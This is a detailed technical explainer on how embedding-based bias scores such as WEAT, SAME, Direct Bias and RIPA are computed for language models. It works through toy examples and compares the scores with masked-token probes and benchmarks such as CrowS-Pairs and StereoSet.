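# How well embedding-based bias scores agree with masked-token probes and with bias in training text

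## What is an embedding-based bias score, and what would make it valid?

An embedding-based bias score estimates how strongly a language model associates a word such as "nurse" with one social group rather than another. Researchers compute it from the model's embeddings, which represent each word as a vector, or list of numbers. Words with related meanings tend to have vectors that point in similar directions. If the vector for "nurse" is closer in direction to the vector for "she" than to the one for "he", the score indicates a stronger association with women than with men.

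Embedding-based bias scores spread after *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) reproduced a range of human biases using only word vectors from web text. Psychologists had measured the same biases by timing how quickly people pair two ideas. Some of the associations were innocuous, like those about flowers and insects. Others concerned race and gender, and some matched the actual distribution of men and women across careers. The method, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), was first used to show that bias was present. Other researchers soon put it to more demanding uses, such as ranking models by how biased they are and judging whether a method for removing bias had worked.

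Every such score needs two kinds of words. Target words are the ones being tested, usually occupations. Attribute words stand for the social groups and come in matched lists, such as "she", "female" and "woman" against "he", "male" and "man". The targets must be words that ought to be neutral. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024) point out in *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings* that "aunt" is female by definition, so its closeness to "she" is not a fault in a model, whereas nothing in the meaning of "nurse" implies a gender.

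### How words become vectors

These vectors are called embeddings. They rest on the distributional hypothesis, an observation linguists made in the 1950s that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) illustrates it with the word "ongchoi". Someone who reads that ongchoi is delicious sauteed with garlic and superb over rice, and who has seen spinach and chard in similar contexts, will guess that it is a leafy green.

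A program can make the same inference by counting. For each word, it records how often every other word occurs within, say, four words on either side, and that row of counts is the word's vector. In Jurafsky and Martin's counts from Wikipedia, "digital" has "computer" nearby 1,670 times and "pie" 5 times, while "cherry" has "computer" nearby twice and "pie" 442 times.

Word2vec, a widely used method, replaces these very long rows with short vectors of roughly 50 to 1,000 numbers, which it learns by prediction. Every word starts with a random vector. At each word in the text, the program shifts that word's vector towards the vectors of its neighbours and away from those of a few words drawn at random from the vocabulary. (Each word has two vectors, one for when it is the word in focus and one for when it is a neighbour.) Two words that appear near the same words therefore end up with vectors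 that point in similar directions, even if the two never appear together. Social patterns in the text affect the vectors in the same way. If "nurse" and "she" have largely the same neighbours, their vectors become similar, even if no sentence states that nurses are women. GloVe, the model that Caliskan and colleagues used, starts from co-occurrence counts over the whole corpus, and it also tends to give similar vectors to words with similar neighbours.

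Word2vec and GloVe produce static embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every sentence. BERT, a 2018 model used in most experiments on this subject, produces contextual embeddings, in which a word's vector depends on the words around it. For example, "stick" gets different vectors in "a stick" and "let's stick to the plan". This helps with language processing but complicates bias measurement, because a word like "nurse" no longer has a single vector. The researcher has to choose a sentence to put the word in and decide which of the model's vectors to read. Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) found in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* that bias results depend heavily on both choices.

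### Cosine similarity

The usual way to express how closely two vectors point in the same direction is the cosine of the angle between them. To compute it, one multiplies the vectors number by number, adds up the products (this sum is the dot product), and divides by the lengths of both vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

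Suppose a toy model has vectors of two numbers, with "he" at (3, 4), "she" at (4, 3) and "nurse" at (12, 5). The vectors for "he" and "she" have length 5, and the vector for "nurse" has length 13. The dot product of "nurse" and "she" is 12 × 4 + 5 × 3 = 63, so their cosine is 63/65, or about 0.97. The dot product of "nurse" and "he" is 12 × 3 + 5 × 4 = 56, so their cosine is 56/65, or about 0.86. The difference, about 0.11 in favour of "she", is a simple cosine-based bias score for "nurse". An occupation at (7, 7) would have the same cosine with both pronouns, so it would score zero.

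Doubling the vector for "nurse" to (24, 10) changes neither cosine, because cosine depends only on direction. This is useful because, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, frequent words have longer count-based vectors, so a raw dot product would make them look similar to everything.

### Masked language models

BERT is a masked language model. To train one, engineers hide some of the words in a large body of text and have the model assign every word in its vocabulary a probability of filling each gap. They then adjust the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the hidden word, and repeat this over the whole corpus. If two words of "the early bird catches the worm" are hidden, the model predicts them from the other four. It uses the words on both sides of a gap, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes this from causal language modelling, which uses only the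 words to the left. After training, anyone can give the model a new sentence with a gap and read off the probabilities. In an example from Delobelle and colleagues, the first word is missing before "is a doctor", and BERT gives "He" a probability of 0.615.

Today's leading systems are generative models, which produce text by predicting the next word from the words so far, rather than masked models. The August 2026 release of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook (2026) reflects this change by covering next-word models in its first volume and masked models in a chapter of its second, among advanced topics. The fill-in-the-gap test can't be applied directly to next-word models, because they would have to fill the gap before "is a doctor" without access to the word "doctor". Most of the evidence on whether embedding-based scores work comes from masked models and earlier static embeddings.

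### Why a score needs checking

Nobody can observe a model's true bias directly, so a bias score is an imperfect stand-in for it. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (Van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues, 2022) likens this to using an IQ test to measure intelligence, which psychologists cannot observe either. Delobelle and colleagues compared a range of bias scores on models of the BERT family and found that many were incompatible with one another. When two scores conflict for the same model, at least one of them is not measuring what its users think, and the scores alone don't show which one.

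To test whether a score is valid, researchers compare it with a reference measure, another quantity whose meaning is better understood. Most of the literature relies on two such measures.

Unmasking bias comes from the fill-in-the-gap test. The researcher blanks out the pronoun in a sentence about a nurse, reads the model's probabilities for "he" and "she", and divides one by the sum of the two. If "she" gets 0.6 and "he" gets 0.2, the unmasking bias towards "she" is 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75. This score serves as a proxy for what the model learned. The model is trained to fill gaps, so the probabilities are a fairly direct record of its learned associations, whereas the angles between its vectors are a by-product of training.

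The other is corpus bias, which is how much more often a target word occurs with one group's words than with the other's in the training text. It is useful because experimenters can set its size in advance by writing the training sentences themselves, for example with "nurse" taking a female pronoun in exactly 70% of them.

Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*, used both in one design. They retrained BERT on sentences with a chosen gender ratio for each occupation, used gap-filling to confirm that the model had learned the ratios, and then tested whether cosine-based scores reflected them. The gap-filling probabilities help to show whether a mismatch between a score and the training text arises because the score is bad or because the model never learned the pattern.

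Neither masked-token probes nor bias in training text gives a definitive measure of a model's bias. Van der Wal and colleagues treat the bias of a dataset, like that of a model, as unobservable, with word counts as only one way to estimate it. They also note that a model can acquire bias from sources other than its text. For example, compressing a model may amplify existing bias. Delobelle and colleagues recommend avoiding embedding-based scores and testing finished systems on their actual tasks instead. Schröder and colleagues reply that such tests mix the bias of the embeddings with any bias the task introduces, and van der Wal and colleagues add that results from one application may not carry over to another. These objections are reasons to measure a model's internal bias, but they are not evidence that cosine-based scores do so.

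### Validity, reliability and correlation

A measure is valid if it measures what its users intend it to measure, so that differences in the score correspond to differences in the thing itself. It is reliable if repeating the measurement gives the same result. A score that counted the letters in each occupation's name would be reliable but not a valid measure of gender bias. It is also common for a score based on a sound idea to be unreliable, changing when someone replaces the attribute words with their plurals, rewords the sentences around the target, or retrains the model from a different random starting point. Some of this instability comes from the model rather than the score. Van der Wal and colleagues mention rare words, whose embeddings are unreliable because the model had few examples to learn from.

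To test a score's validity against a reference measure, researchers usually compute the correlation between the two. The correlation coefficient r measures how closely they follow a straight line when plotted against each other. For each occupation, one subtracts the average score from the score and the average reference value from the reference value, then multiplies the two differences. One then sums these products over all occupations and scales the result so that r falls between −1 and 1. If r is 1, the points lie exactly on a rising line; if it is −1, they lie exactly on a falling line; and if it is 0, there is no straight-line relation.

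R-squared is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit on the other explains. With only two quantities, it equals the square of r, so an r of 0.5 leaves three quarters of the variation unexplained. Squaring also removes the sign, so r values of −0.8 and 0.8 both give 0.64. Schröder and colleagues accepted that a model had learned its planted bias only if the R-squared between training ratios and gap-filling probabilities was above 0.7, which corresponds to an r of about 0.84.

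Correlation does not depend on a score's units or zero point. Suppose three occupations have an unmasking bias towards "he" of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, where 0.5 is neutral. A score that gives them −0.03, 0 and 0.03 correlates perfectly with these values. So does a score that gives them 0.02, 0.05 and 0.08, although it places all three on the male side.

### Detecting a bias and measuring its size

A score can be good enough to detect a bias without being good enough to measure how large it is. A clear positive result shows that there is a bias, but the lack of one shows much less. Schröder and colleagues stress that WEAT, as a statistical test, can confirm that a stereotype exists in a model but cannot prove that none does. To say that one model is more biased than another, or that a repair has halved the bias, we need to measure how large the bias is. Van der Wal and colleagues warn that a score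 twice as high need not mean twice the bias, just as a child who can work out two of the factorials 8!, 9! and 10! is not twice as good at arithmetic as a child who can work out one.

The toy model shows one way that the size of a difference in cosines can mislead. Its vectors for "he" and "she" are only 16 degrees apart, so even a highly stereotyped occupation's cosines with them can differ by at most 0.28. If the two vectors were at right angles, the maximum would be 1.41. A difference of 0.11 is therefore a considerable lean in the toy model, but would be a slight one in a model with vectors at right angles.

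Scores for whole lists of words can even fall when bias grows. WEAT compares two groups of occupations by dividing the gap between their average leans by the spread of leans across all the words, which gives a score between −2 and 2. If two male-typed occupations each lean 0.02 towards "he" and two female-typed ones each lean 0.02 towards "she", the score is the maximum of 2. If one occupation in each pair leans 0.10 instead, the gap grows, but the spread grows proportionally more, so the score drops to 1.66.

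Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2021) reported a far steeper fall on BERT in the first version of *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*. The WEAT score was 1.73 for "footballer" and "bishop" against "hairdresser" and "sociologist". It fell to almost exactly zero when they replaced "bishop" with "lawmaker" and "sociologist" with "nurse", words they described as more strongly stereotyped. The formula cannot give less than about 1.15 if both words in one pair lean further towards "he" than both words in the other, so either one of the new words leaned the unexpected way or the figures contain an error.

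## What do the cosine-based scores compute, and what can they miss?

Most cosine-based scores start with a target word's average similarity to one group's attribute words, minus its average similarity to the other group's. They differ in what they divide this by, how they combine the results for a list of words, and whether they record which group each word is closer to. These choices determine which biases a score can miss.

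### WEAT and SEAT

WEAT takes four lists of words. Two are attribute lists, say A ("she", "female", "woman") and B ("he", "male", "man"). The other two, X and Y, are target lists that the researcher expects to lean in opposite directions, such as "nurse" and "hairdresser" against "engineer" and "plumber". The word-level score for a target word w is

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

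It is positive if w is closer to the female words. With one word in each attribute list, it is simply the difference in cosines from the toy model, 0.11 for "nurse". The set-level score, or effect size, compares the two target lists:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

A positive d means the association runs in the direction the researcher expected, and a negative d means it runs in the opposite direction. Papers differ on which lists they call targets. *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes* (2024), for example, uses female and male terms as targets and art and science terms as attributes. Swapping these roles can change the effect size even though the four lists are the same, because the numerator stays the same but the denominator is the spread over different words.

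WEAT's design comes from the Implicit Association Test, a reaction-time test from psychology. In an early draft of the WEAT paper, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) compared how close the names of 25 flowers and 25 insects were to pleasant and unpleasant words. The effect size was 1.50, against 1.35 for 32 people who took the reaction-time test. But they warn against comparing such numbers directly. The human figure reflects variation between people, while WEAT uses variation between words.

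The two scales also have different shapes. Let G be the gap between the two lists' means, and V the average variance within the lists. For lists of equal length, WEAT's formula becomes

d = G / √(V + G²/4)

The gap appears in the denominator too, so d can never exceed 2. Dividing by the spread within the lists alone would remove this ceiling. An effect size of 1.5 would become about 2.3 and one of 1.9 would become about 6.1, so differences near the top of WEAT's range are larger than they look. The ceiling also depends on how the standard deviation is calculated. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of words and so lowers the maximum to 1.98 for fifty target words and 1.73 for four.

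WEAT also includes a permutation test, which checks whether the gap could be an accident of which words went into which list. The test pools X and Y, then splits the pool into two equal lists in every possible way. For each split, it subtracts the sum of s over the second list from the sum over the first. The p-value is the share of splits that give a larger result than the original. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) explains that without this test, a large effect size might be an artefact of how the vectors are distributed in space. *Global Voices, Local Biases* (2023) notes that the test is one-sided, so a negative effect size with a p-value above 0.95 indicates a significant association in the opposite direction.

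*Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) notes that a large effect size does not guarantee a significant result. Short word lists are a particular problem. In *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) proved that with one word in each target list, the effect size is always 2 or −2, however small the difference. When they compared "dog" with "cat" on "womanly" and "manly", the gap was 0.001 and the effect size was 2. They also reversed a result by changing the attribute words. "Door" scored as more male than "curtain" with the attributes "masculine" and "feminine", but as more female with "woman" and "man".

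Ethayarajh and colleagues report a p-value of 0 for both results and call them highly significant, but two words can be split only two ways, so any positive gap gives a p-value of 0. These examples are a good reason to distrust WEAT on tiny lists, but a much weaker reason to distrust a test with 25 words on each side.

The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which Chandler May and colleagues proposed in 2019, applies WEAT's formulas to sentences. The researcher inserts each word into simple templates to make sentences such as "this is a nurse" and uses each sentence's embedding in place of the word's. Like WEAT, SEAT produces an effect size and a p-value, and it inherits every property of WEAT's formulas.

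Applying a cosine-based score to a model like BERT requires choosing templates and which vector to read from the model. *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes* avoids templates by feeding BERT single words, but it still has to choose a vector, so it computes an effect size for each layer and averages them. *Global Voices, Local Biases* compared several ways of extracting a vector and found that averaging over all hidden layers was the most sensitive. That sensitivity is useful for detecting bias, but the most sensitive method isn't necessarily the most accurate.

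### SAME: the same word score, rescaled

WEAT's word-level score has a simple geometric meaning. The cosine of two vectors is the dot product of their unit vectors, meaning the same vectors shrunk or stretched to length 1. Averaging a word's cosines with all the words in A therefore gives the same result as averaging A's unit vectors first and then taking one dot product. If a and b now stand for the mean unit vectors of the two attribute lists, then

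s(w, A, B) = (w/|w|) · a − (w/|w|) · b = (w/|w|) · (a − b) = cos(w, a − b) × |a − b|

The first factor measures how closely the word's vector aligns with the direction from the male words to the female words. The second is the distance between the two lists' means, which is the same for every target word. In the toy model, the unit vectors of "she" and "he" are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). Their difference is (0.2, −0.2), with length 0.28. The cosine of "nurse" with this difference is 0.38, and 0.38 × 0.28 is the score of 0.11.

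Schröder, Schulz and Hammer (2022), in *The SAME Score*, drop the second factor. SAME stands for Scoring Association Means of Word Embeddings, and its formulas for two groups are

SAME(w) = s(w, A, B) / |a − b| = cos(w, a − b)

SAME(T) = mean of |SAME(w)| over all words w in the target list T

The word-level score ranges from −1 to 1 and the set-level score from 0 to 1. SAME needs only one list of target words, so the researcher doesn't have to guess which occupations are biased in which direction.

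Within one model and with fixed attribute lists, the word-level scores of WEAT and SAME differ only by a constant factor, so they have the same correlation with any reference measure. We therefore cannot use these correlations to tell which score is better. The factor matters only when we compare different models or attribute lists.

Whether the rescaling is an improvement depends on what the score is used for. If a model gives "he" and "she" almost the same vector, WEAT's word scores will be tiny. That is appropriate for a search engine that ranks texts by cosine, because swapping the pronoun would hardly change the ranking. SAME divides each word's lean by the largest lean possible in that model, so its scores can still be high. When the vectors for the two attribute lists barely differ, the direction between them may also be mostly noise, which SAME then scales up.

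The 2024 analysis by Schröder and colleagues lists the length of a − b for ten models, using 25 gender word pairs. The lengths range from 0.198 for DistilRoBERTa to 5.206 for XLNet. The XLNet figure cannot come from unit vectors, because a mean of unit vectors has length at most 1, so the difference between two such means has length at most 2. The other nine figures are possible, but the error makes it unclear how they were computed, so the table is weak evidence for how much WEAT's word-level range varies between models.

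SAME also works for more than two groups. One group is the baseline, and each other group defines a direction away from it. The method removes from each direction any component along the earlier ones, which leaves them all at right angles. A word's score is the square root of the sum of its squared cosines with these directions. For example, cosines of 0.3 and 0.4 give a score of 0.5. The order of the groups affects the individual cosines, because any component that two directions share counts toward the earlier one, but it doesn't affect the score.

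The first version of SAME (Schröder et al., 2021) summed absolute values instead. With three groups, its maximum varied between 1 and 1.41 depending on the angle between the two directions, so it lacked the fixed range its designers wanted.

### Direct Bias and its direction

Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues introduced Direct Bias in 2016. It takes one list of target words W, a gender direction g and an exponent c:

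DirectBias(W) = mean of |cos(w, g)|^c over all words w in W

The result lies between 0 and 1. The exponent c sets how much a small cosine counts. A cosine of 0.1 counts as 0.1 if c is 1, but as 0.01 if c is 2.

With c at 1, this is nearly the set-level version of SAME. The important difference is how the direction is chosen. It can be the difference between two word vectors, such as "she" minus "he". To depend less on one pair, Bolukbasi and colleagues combined several pairs with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. SAME instead uses the average difference between the groups.

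PCA can go wrong because the largest variation among gendered words need not be gender. Schröder and colleagues prove this with a two-dimensional example. In a version with simple numbers, one pair has its male word at (−1, 2) and its female word at (1, −2), and another has its male word at (−1, −2) and its female word at (1, 2). In both pairs, the female word is 2 units to the right of the male word, but it is 4 units lower in the first pair and 4 units higher in the second. When we average the two differences, the vertical parts cancel and leave a horizontal direction. PCA uses squared distances, so the vertical parts add up instead, and it picks the vertical direction.

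An occupation at (1, 0) then has a cosine of 0.45 with both female words and −0.45 with both male words, yet its Direct Bias is 0. An occupation at (0, 1) has the same average cosine with each group, yet its Direct Bias is 1, the maximum. The second case is a less convincing objection than the first. Schröder and colleagues describe such a word as equally distant from the two members of each pair, but its cosine is 0.89 with the male word of the first pair and −0.89 with the female word, and these values are swapped in the second pair. The word is neutral only in the sense that these strong, opposite associations cancel out.

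Schröder and colleagues found very low correlations between the directions of 25 gender pairs in BERT. The first principal component mostly followed two outlying pairs, and it summarized the other 23 better when those two were left out. They recommend checking how well the chosen direction matches the individual pairs. If the pairs hardly agree, a single direction may not be enough to represent them, whether it comes from PCA or an average.

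### RIPA and the length of a word's vector

Ethayarajh and colleagues designed the relational inner product association (RIPA) for static embeddings. It uses a dot product where the other scores use a cosine:

RIPA(w) = w · g = |w| × cos(w, g)

Here g is a direction of length 1. For a single pair, it is "she" minus "he", divided by the length of that difference. For several pairs, it is again the first principal component, so the problem with PCA also applies here. The score takes one target word and a list of ordered pairs, and returns a signed number between −|w| and |w|. In the toy model, "nurse" scores 4.95. Doubling its vector raises this to 9.90 but leaves its SAME score at 0.38.

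Ethayarajh and colleagues keep vector length because it contains information. If a static embedding reproduced its training statistics perfectly, RIPA for the pair "she" and "he" would be proportional to the logarithm of the probability of finding the target word near "she" divided by the probability of finding it near "he". Cosines don't preserve this relationship, and Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this makes WEAT sensitive to how common the attribute words are. Schröder and colleagues reply that nobody has shown how much vector length affects fairness in practice, and that applications such as document clustering often use cosine similarity directly. They also prefer set-level scores to weight each word equally, regardless of vector length.

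Cosine-based scores and RIPA can differ even on which words count as neutral. Suppose that "she" in the toy model has a vector twice as long, at (8, 6), while "he" stays at (3, 4). An occupation at (7, 7) still has equal cosines with both pronouns, so WEAT and SAME give it a score of zero. But its dot product with "she" is now twice its dot product with "he", and its RIPA is 9.1 towards "she".

RIPA has no significance test. Ethayarajh and colleagues explain that a word's association is more likely to be spurious if the word rarely occurred with the attribute words in training, and the vectors alone don't show how often it did. The same objection applies to WEAT's p-value because it depends only on how the chosen words compare with one another.

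They also consider RIPA robust to the choice of word pairs, so that "king" and "queen" could replace "man" and "woman" with little effect. This holds only if the pairs have roughly the same difference vector, and the 25 pairs in BERT clearly did not. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) notes that the choice of pairs can change RIPA scores significantly. For direct gender bias, it reports the minimum, median and maximum RIPA across all pairs of feminine and masculine words.

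### MAC

Mean Average Cosine Similarity (MAC), which Thomas Manzini and colleagues proposed in 2019 for cases with more than two groups, does not compare the groups at all. It takes a list of target words and any number of attribute lists, and averages the cosine distance between them:

MAC(T) = mean of (1 − average cosine of w with a group's words), over all target words w and all groups

If an occupation has an average cosine of 0.9 with the female words and 0.1 with the male words, its MAC is the mean of the two, 0.5. An occupation with an average cosine of 0.5 with each group also gets 0.5, so MAC can't distinguish a highly gendered word from a neutral one. It also changes whenever target words move closer to or further from all the groups. Schröder and colleagues argue against using MAC at all, and it seems unsuitable as a measure of bias.

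### Two requirements for measuring the size of a bias

Schröder and colleagues propose two requirements for any score meant to measure the size of a bias. The first, comparability, is that the highest and lowest possible scores for a given number of target words must not depend on the attribute vectors. Otherwise, the same score could indicate a near-maximum bias in one model and a slight bias in another. The second, trustworthiness, is that the score takes its "no bias" value if and only if every target word is equally similar to all the groups. Biases in opposite directions must not cancel out, since each could do harm.

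| Score | Comparable range? | Zero only when no word is biased? |
|---|---|---|
| WEAT, word level | No, the limits are plus and minus the length of a − b | Yes |
| WEAT and SEAT effect size | Yes, −2 to 2 | No |
| Direct Bias | Yes, 0 to 1 | No, if PCA picks a misleading direction |
| MAC | No | No |
| SAME | Yes, −1 to 1 for a word and 0 to 1 for a list | Yes |

SAME meets the first requirement because a word vector can always point exactly along a − b, or at right angles to it, wherever the attribute words lie. It meets the second because an average of absolute values is zero only if every value is zero. The first version of the preprint claimed comparability for MAC, but the 2022 version reversed this. The reversal is correct because MAC's limits are 1 plus or minus the length of the mean of all the groups' vectors, which differs between models. RIPA is hard to place in the table. Its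 limits don't depend on the attribute words, but they grow with the length of the target word's vector, so its raw values are not comparable between models whose vectors differ in length. RIPA also differs in which words it treats as neutral.

Schröder and colleagues call the first requirement a necessary condition for comparing models, but it is far from sufficient. In a space of 50 dimensions, randomly oriented vectors have an average absolute cosine of about 0.11 with any fixed direction. In BERT's 768 dimensions, the average is about 0.03. Occupation vectors with no systematic gender bias could therefore get a SAME score about four times as high in the 50-dimensional space, even though the score ranges from 0 to 1 in both.

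### When the effect size falls as the bias grows

WEAT's effect size meets the comparability requirement, but it can fall when bias grows, as the earlier example with four occupations showed. A change in a single occupation's score is enough. The scores again start at 0.02 for both occupations in X and −0.02 for both in Y, so the gap between the means is 0.04 and the effect size, using the population standard deviation, is 2.

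If one occupation in X leans much further, so that the scores are 0.30 and 0.02 against −0.02 and −0.02, the gap grows from 0.04 to 0.18. The overall mean is 0.07, and the four scores differ from it by 0.23, −0.05, −0.09 and −0.09. The mean of the squared differences is 0.0179, so the standard deviation is 0.134. The effect size is 0.18 / 0.134, or about 1.35. It has fallen by a third, even though no word has become less biased, because the two scores in X now differ widely and raise the standard deviation.

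Schröder and colleagues (2024) describe a similar case in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They computed word-level scores for stereotypically male and female job titles. With a small selection of titles, the two groups were clearly separate. With a larger selection, they were not quite separate, yet the effect size was higher. In the first GPT model, where scores for male and female titles were distributed similarly, the effect size was low. They conclude that large differences in effect size can still reveal real differences in bias.

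### Skew and stereotype

WEAT's effect size also ignores any lean that all the target words share. In 2021, Daniel de Vassimon Manela and colleagues distinguished skew, the average lean of all the target words towards one group, from stereotype, the difference in lean between target words. A model in which every occupation leans equally towards "he" has skew but no stereotype.

Schröder and colleagues score skew as the mean of the signed word-level SAME scores and stereotype as their standard deviation. Their printed formula for the stereotype score divides by the number of words outside the square root, which is presumably a misprint, because it would make the result shrink as the list grows. The table below applies the set-level scores to five sets of word-level SAME scores. WEAT's effect size is the same for these as for its own word scores, because the two differ only by a constant factor,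 which cancels.

| Scores in X | Scores in Y | WEAT effect size | SAME | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02, 0.02 | −0.02, −0.02 | 2 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.30, 0.02 | −0.02, −0.02 | 1.35 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 0.32, 0.32 | 0.28, 0.28 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| 0.10, −0.10 | 0.10, −0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.10 | undefined | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

The first and third rows have the same effect size, although every occupation in the third leans heavily towards the same group. All four words in the fourth row are biased, but the effect size is zero because the researcher's grouping doesn't match the directions of their biases. In the fifth, the word scores are all the same, so the formula divides by zero, as it would for a perfectly fair model in which every word scored zero.

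SAME detects the bias in all five rows but not its direction. The last two rows get the same score for very different patterns, and reversing every sign in the table would not change SAME. A model that associated nurses with men and engineers with women could therefore get the same SAME score as one with the usual stereotypes. The skew score records a direction. Skew and stereotype are both zero only if no word is biased, but either one can be zero when words are biased, as their columns show.

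### Biases outside the chosen word pairs

A SAME score of zero means only that each target word has no average lean across the chosen attribute words. The occupation at (0, 1) in the PCA example would score zero, even though it leans strongly towards the male word in one pair and the female word in the other. Ethayarajh and colleagues make the related point that a word that is neutral between "man" and "woman" may still lean towards a word outside the list, such as "policeman" or "policewoman".

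In 2019, Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg examined embeddings after other researchers had tried to remove gender bias, and found that stereotypically male and female words still formed separate clusters. Schröder and colleagues don't accept this as evidence against cosine-based scores. They suggest that the removal may have been incomplete, or that the clusters may reflect other differences between the words, such as types of work that happen to be associated with gender. Even if the second explanation is right, a system that sorts people by occupation could still use the clusters to treat men and women differently.

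## How do masked-token probes work, and how reliable are they as a reference?

Masked-token probes, the fill-in-the-gap tests used to measure unmasking bias, need checking before they can serve as a reference for cosine-based scores. Their results can depend heavily on the sentence's wording and on how common the filler words are.

### From one template to many

In the earlier example, the model gave "he" a probability of 0.2 and "she" 0.6, so the unmasking bias of "nurse" towards "she" was 0.75. That figure comes from a single template, such as "[blank] is a nurse", but in practice researchers insert the word into several templates and average the results.

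Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *So Can We Use Intrinsic Bias Measures or Not?*, write this as two formulas for the unmasking bias of a target word t towards a group g:

p(g | s, t) = P(g | s, t) / (sum of P(k | s, t) over all groups k)

p(g | t) = mean of p(g | s, t) over all templates s

Here P(g | s, t) is the probability that the model fills the blank in template s with group g's word.

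Because the division comes before the averaging, every template has the same weight. If a second template gives the male and female words a probability of only 0.01 each, its share for the female word is 0.5, and the average over both templates is 0.625. Adding the raw probabilities first would have given 0.74, because the first template would have dominated. The drawback is that a template in which neither word makes much sense counts as much as a natural one.

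The formulas work for any number of groups. Schröder and colleagues summarize each occupation with one number, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far its shares are from equal. This number doesn't show which group has the larger share, so an occupation with a 75% share for "she" gets the same value as one with a 75% share for "he".

### Dividing by the prior

Unmasking bias combines the effect of the word "nurse" with the model's general tendency to write "he" or "she" in such a sentence. Keita Kurita and colleagues separate the two in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*. They run the template a second time with the occupation hidden as well, as in "[blank] is a [blank]", and read the probability of each pronoun at the first blank. This is the pronoun's prior probability, and they measure how much the occupation raises it:

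increase(she) = log( P(she | "[blank] is a nurse") / P(she | "[blank] is a [blank]") )

log probability bias score = increase(she) − increase(he)

In the made-up example below, the model strongly favours "he" when it knows nothing about the occupation.

| Sentence | P(he) | P(she) | Unmasking bias towards "she" | Log probability bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [blank] is a [blank] | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 | |
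| [blank] is a nurse | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 2.48 |
| [blank] is a clerk | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

"Clerk" raises the probability of "she" by half and that of "he" by only an eighth, so its log probability bias score leans slightly towards "she". Its unmasking bias leans towards "he" because that measure doesn't divide by the prior probabilities, and the model gives "he" a higher probability even without "clerk".

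Which figure is better depends on the question. Unmasking bias measures what the model would write, and we can compare it directly with the share of female pronouns in the training text. The log probability bias score isolates the occupation's effect, so it removes much of the skew that all occupations share.

The score also equals the logarithm of P(she)/P(he) for the occupation, minus the same logarithm for the sentence with two blanks. Within a template, the second term is the same for every occupation, apart from the difference between "a" and "an". The two scores therefore put the occupations in the same order, so the choice between them should matter little for correlations within a template.

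### Scores for pairs of sentences

Templates are short and artificial, so some researchers have asked crowd workers to write more natural test sentences. Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020), in *CrowS-Pairs*, collected 1,508 pairs covering nine kinds of bias, including race, religion and age. The sentences in each pair differ only in the words that identify a group, and one sentence is more stereotypical than the other. To illustrate the scoring, they use "John ran into his old football friend" and the same sentence with "Shaniqua" and "her". The score leaves the group words visible, hides each of the shared words in turn and adds up the log probabilities:

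CrowS-Pairs(S) = sum of log P(u | the rest of S) over all shared words u

This kind of sum is called a pseudo-log-likelihood. It stands in for the probability of a whole sentence, which a masked model doesn't provide directly. Nangia and colleagues leave the group words out of the sum, since "John" may be more probable than "Shaniqua" only because it appears more often in the training text.

A model's overall result is the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotypical sentence gets the higher score, and 50% is neutral. BERT got 60.5%, and the related models RoBERTa and ALBERT got 64.1% and 67.0%. *Dutch CrowS-Pairs* (2025) applies the same formula to Dutch, French and English models.

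Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020), in *StereoSet*, keep the group fixed and change the description. One of their sentences is "Girls tend to be more [blank] than boys", with the options "soft" (the stereotype), "determined" (the anti-stereotype) and "fish" (unrelated). Here the score comes from the words that differ:

StereoSet(S) = mean of log P(m | the shared words) over the parts m of the filler

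The stereotype score, ss, is the percentage of cases in which the stereotype is more probable than the anti-stereotype. The unrelated option provides a language modelling score, lms, which is the percentage of cases in which a meaningful word beats the meaningless one. Nadeem and colleagues combine the two:

icat = lms × min(ss, 100 − ss) / 50

A model that picks at random has an ss of 50, which looks perfectly fair, but its icat is only 50 out of 100. *AmchiBias* (Barbosa, Padó and Weeber, 2026) tested five multilingual models on stereotypes about communities in the Indian state of Goa. In Konkani, the local language, the bias scores were close to 50%. However, a language modelling score indicated that the models understood too little Konkani, so those scores are not evidence that the models were unbiased.

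Both datasets can also register preferences that have little to do with the group. *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures* (Pikuliak, Beňová and Bachratý, 2023) rewrote StereoSet's sentences for other groups, for example by replacing women with men. RoBERTa's scores for the original and rewritten sentences had correlations of 0.88 to 0.96, though the scores should have changed a lot if stereotypes drove them. RoBERTa favoured the stereotypical word in 71% of the original gender sentences and 64% of the rewritten ones. Part of the reason is that some fillers are more common than others. The scores had a correlation of 0.28 to 0.41 with the relative frequency of the two words.

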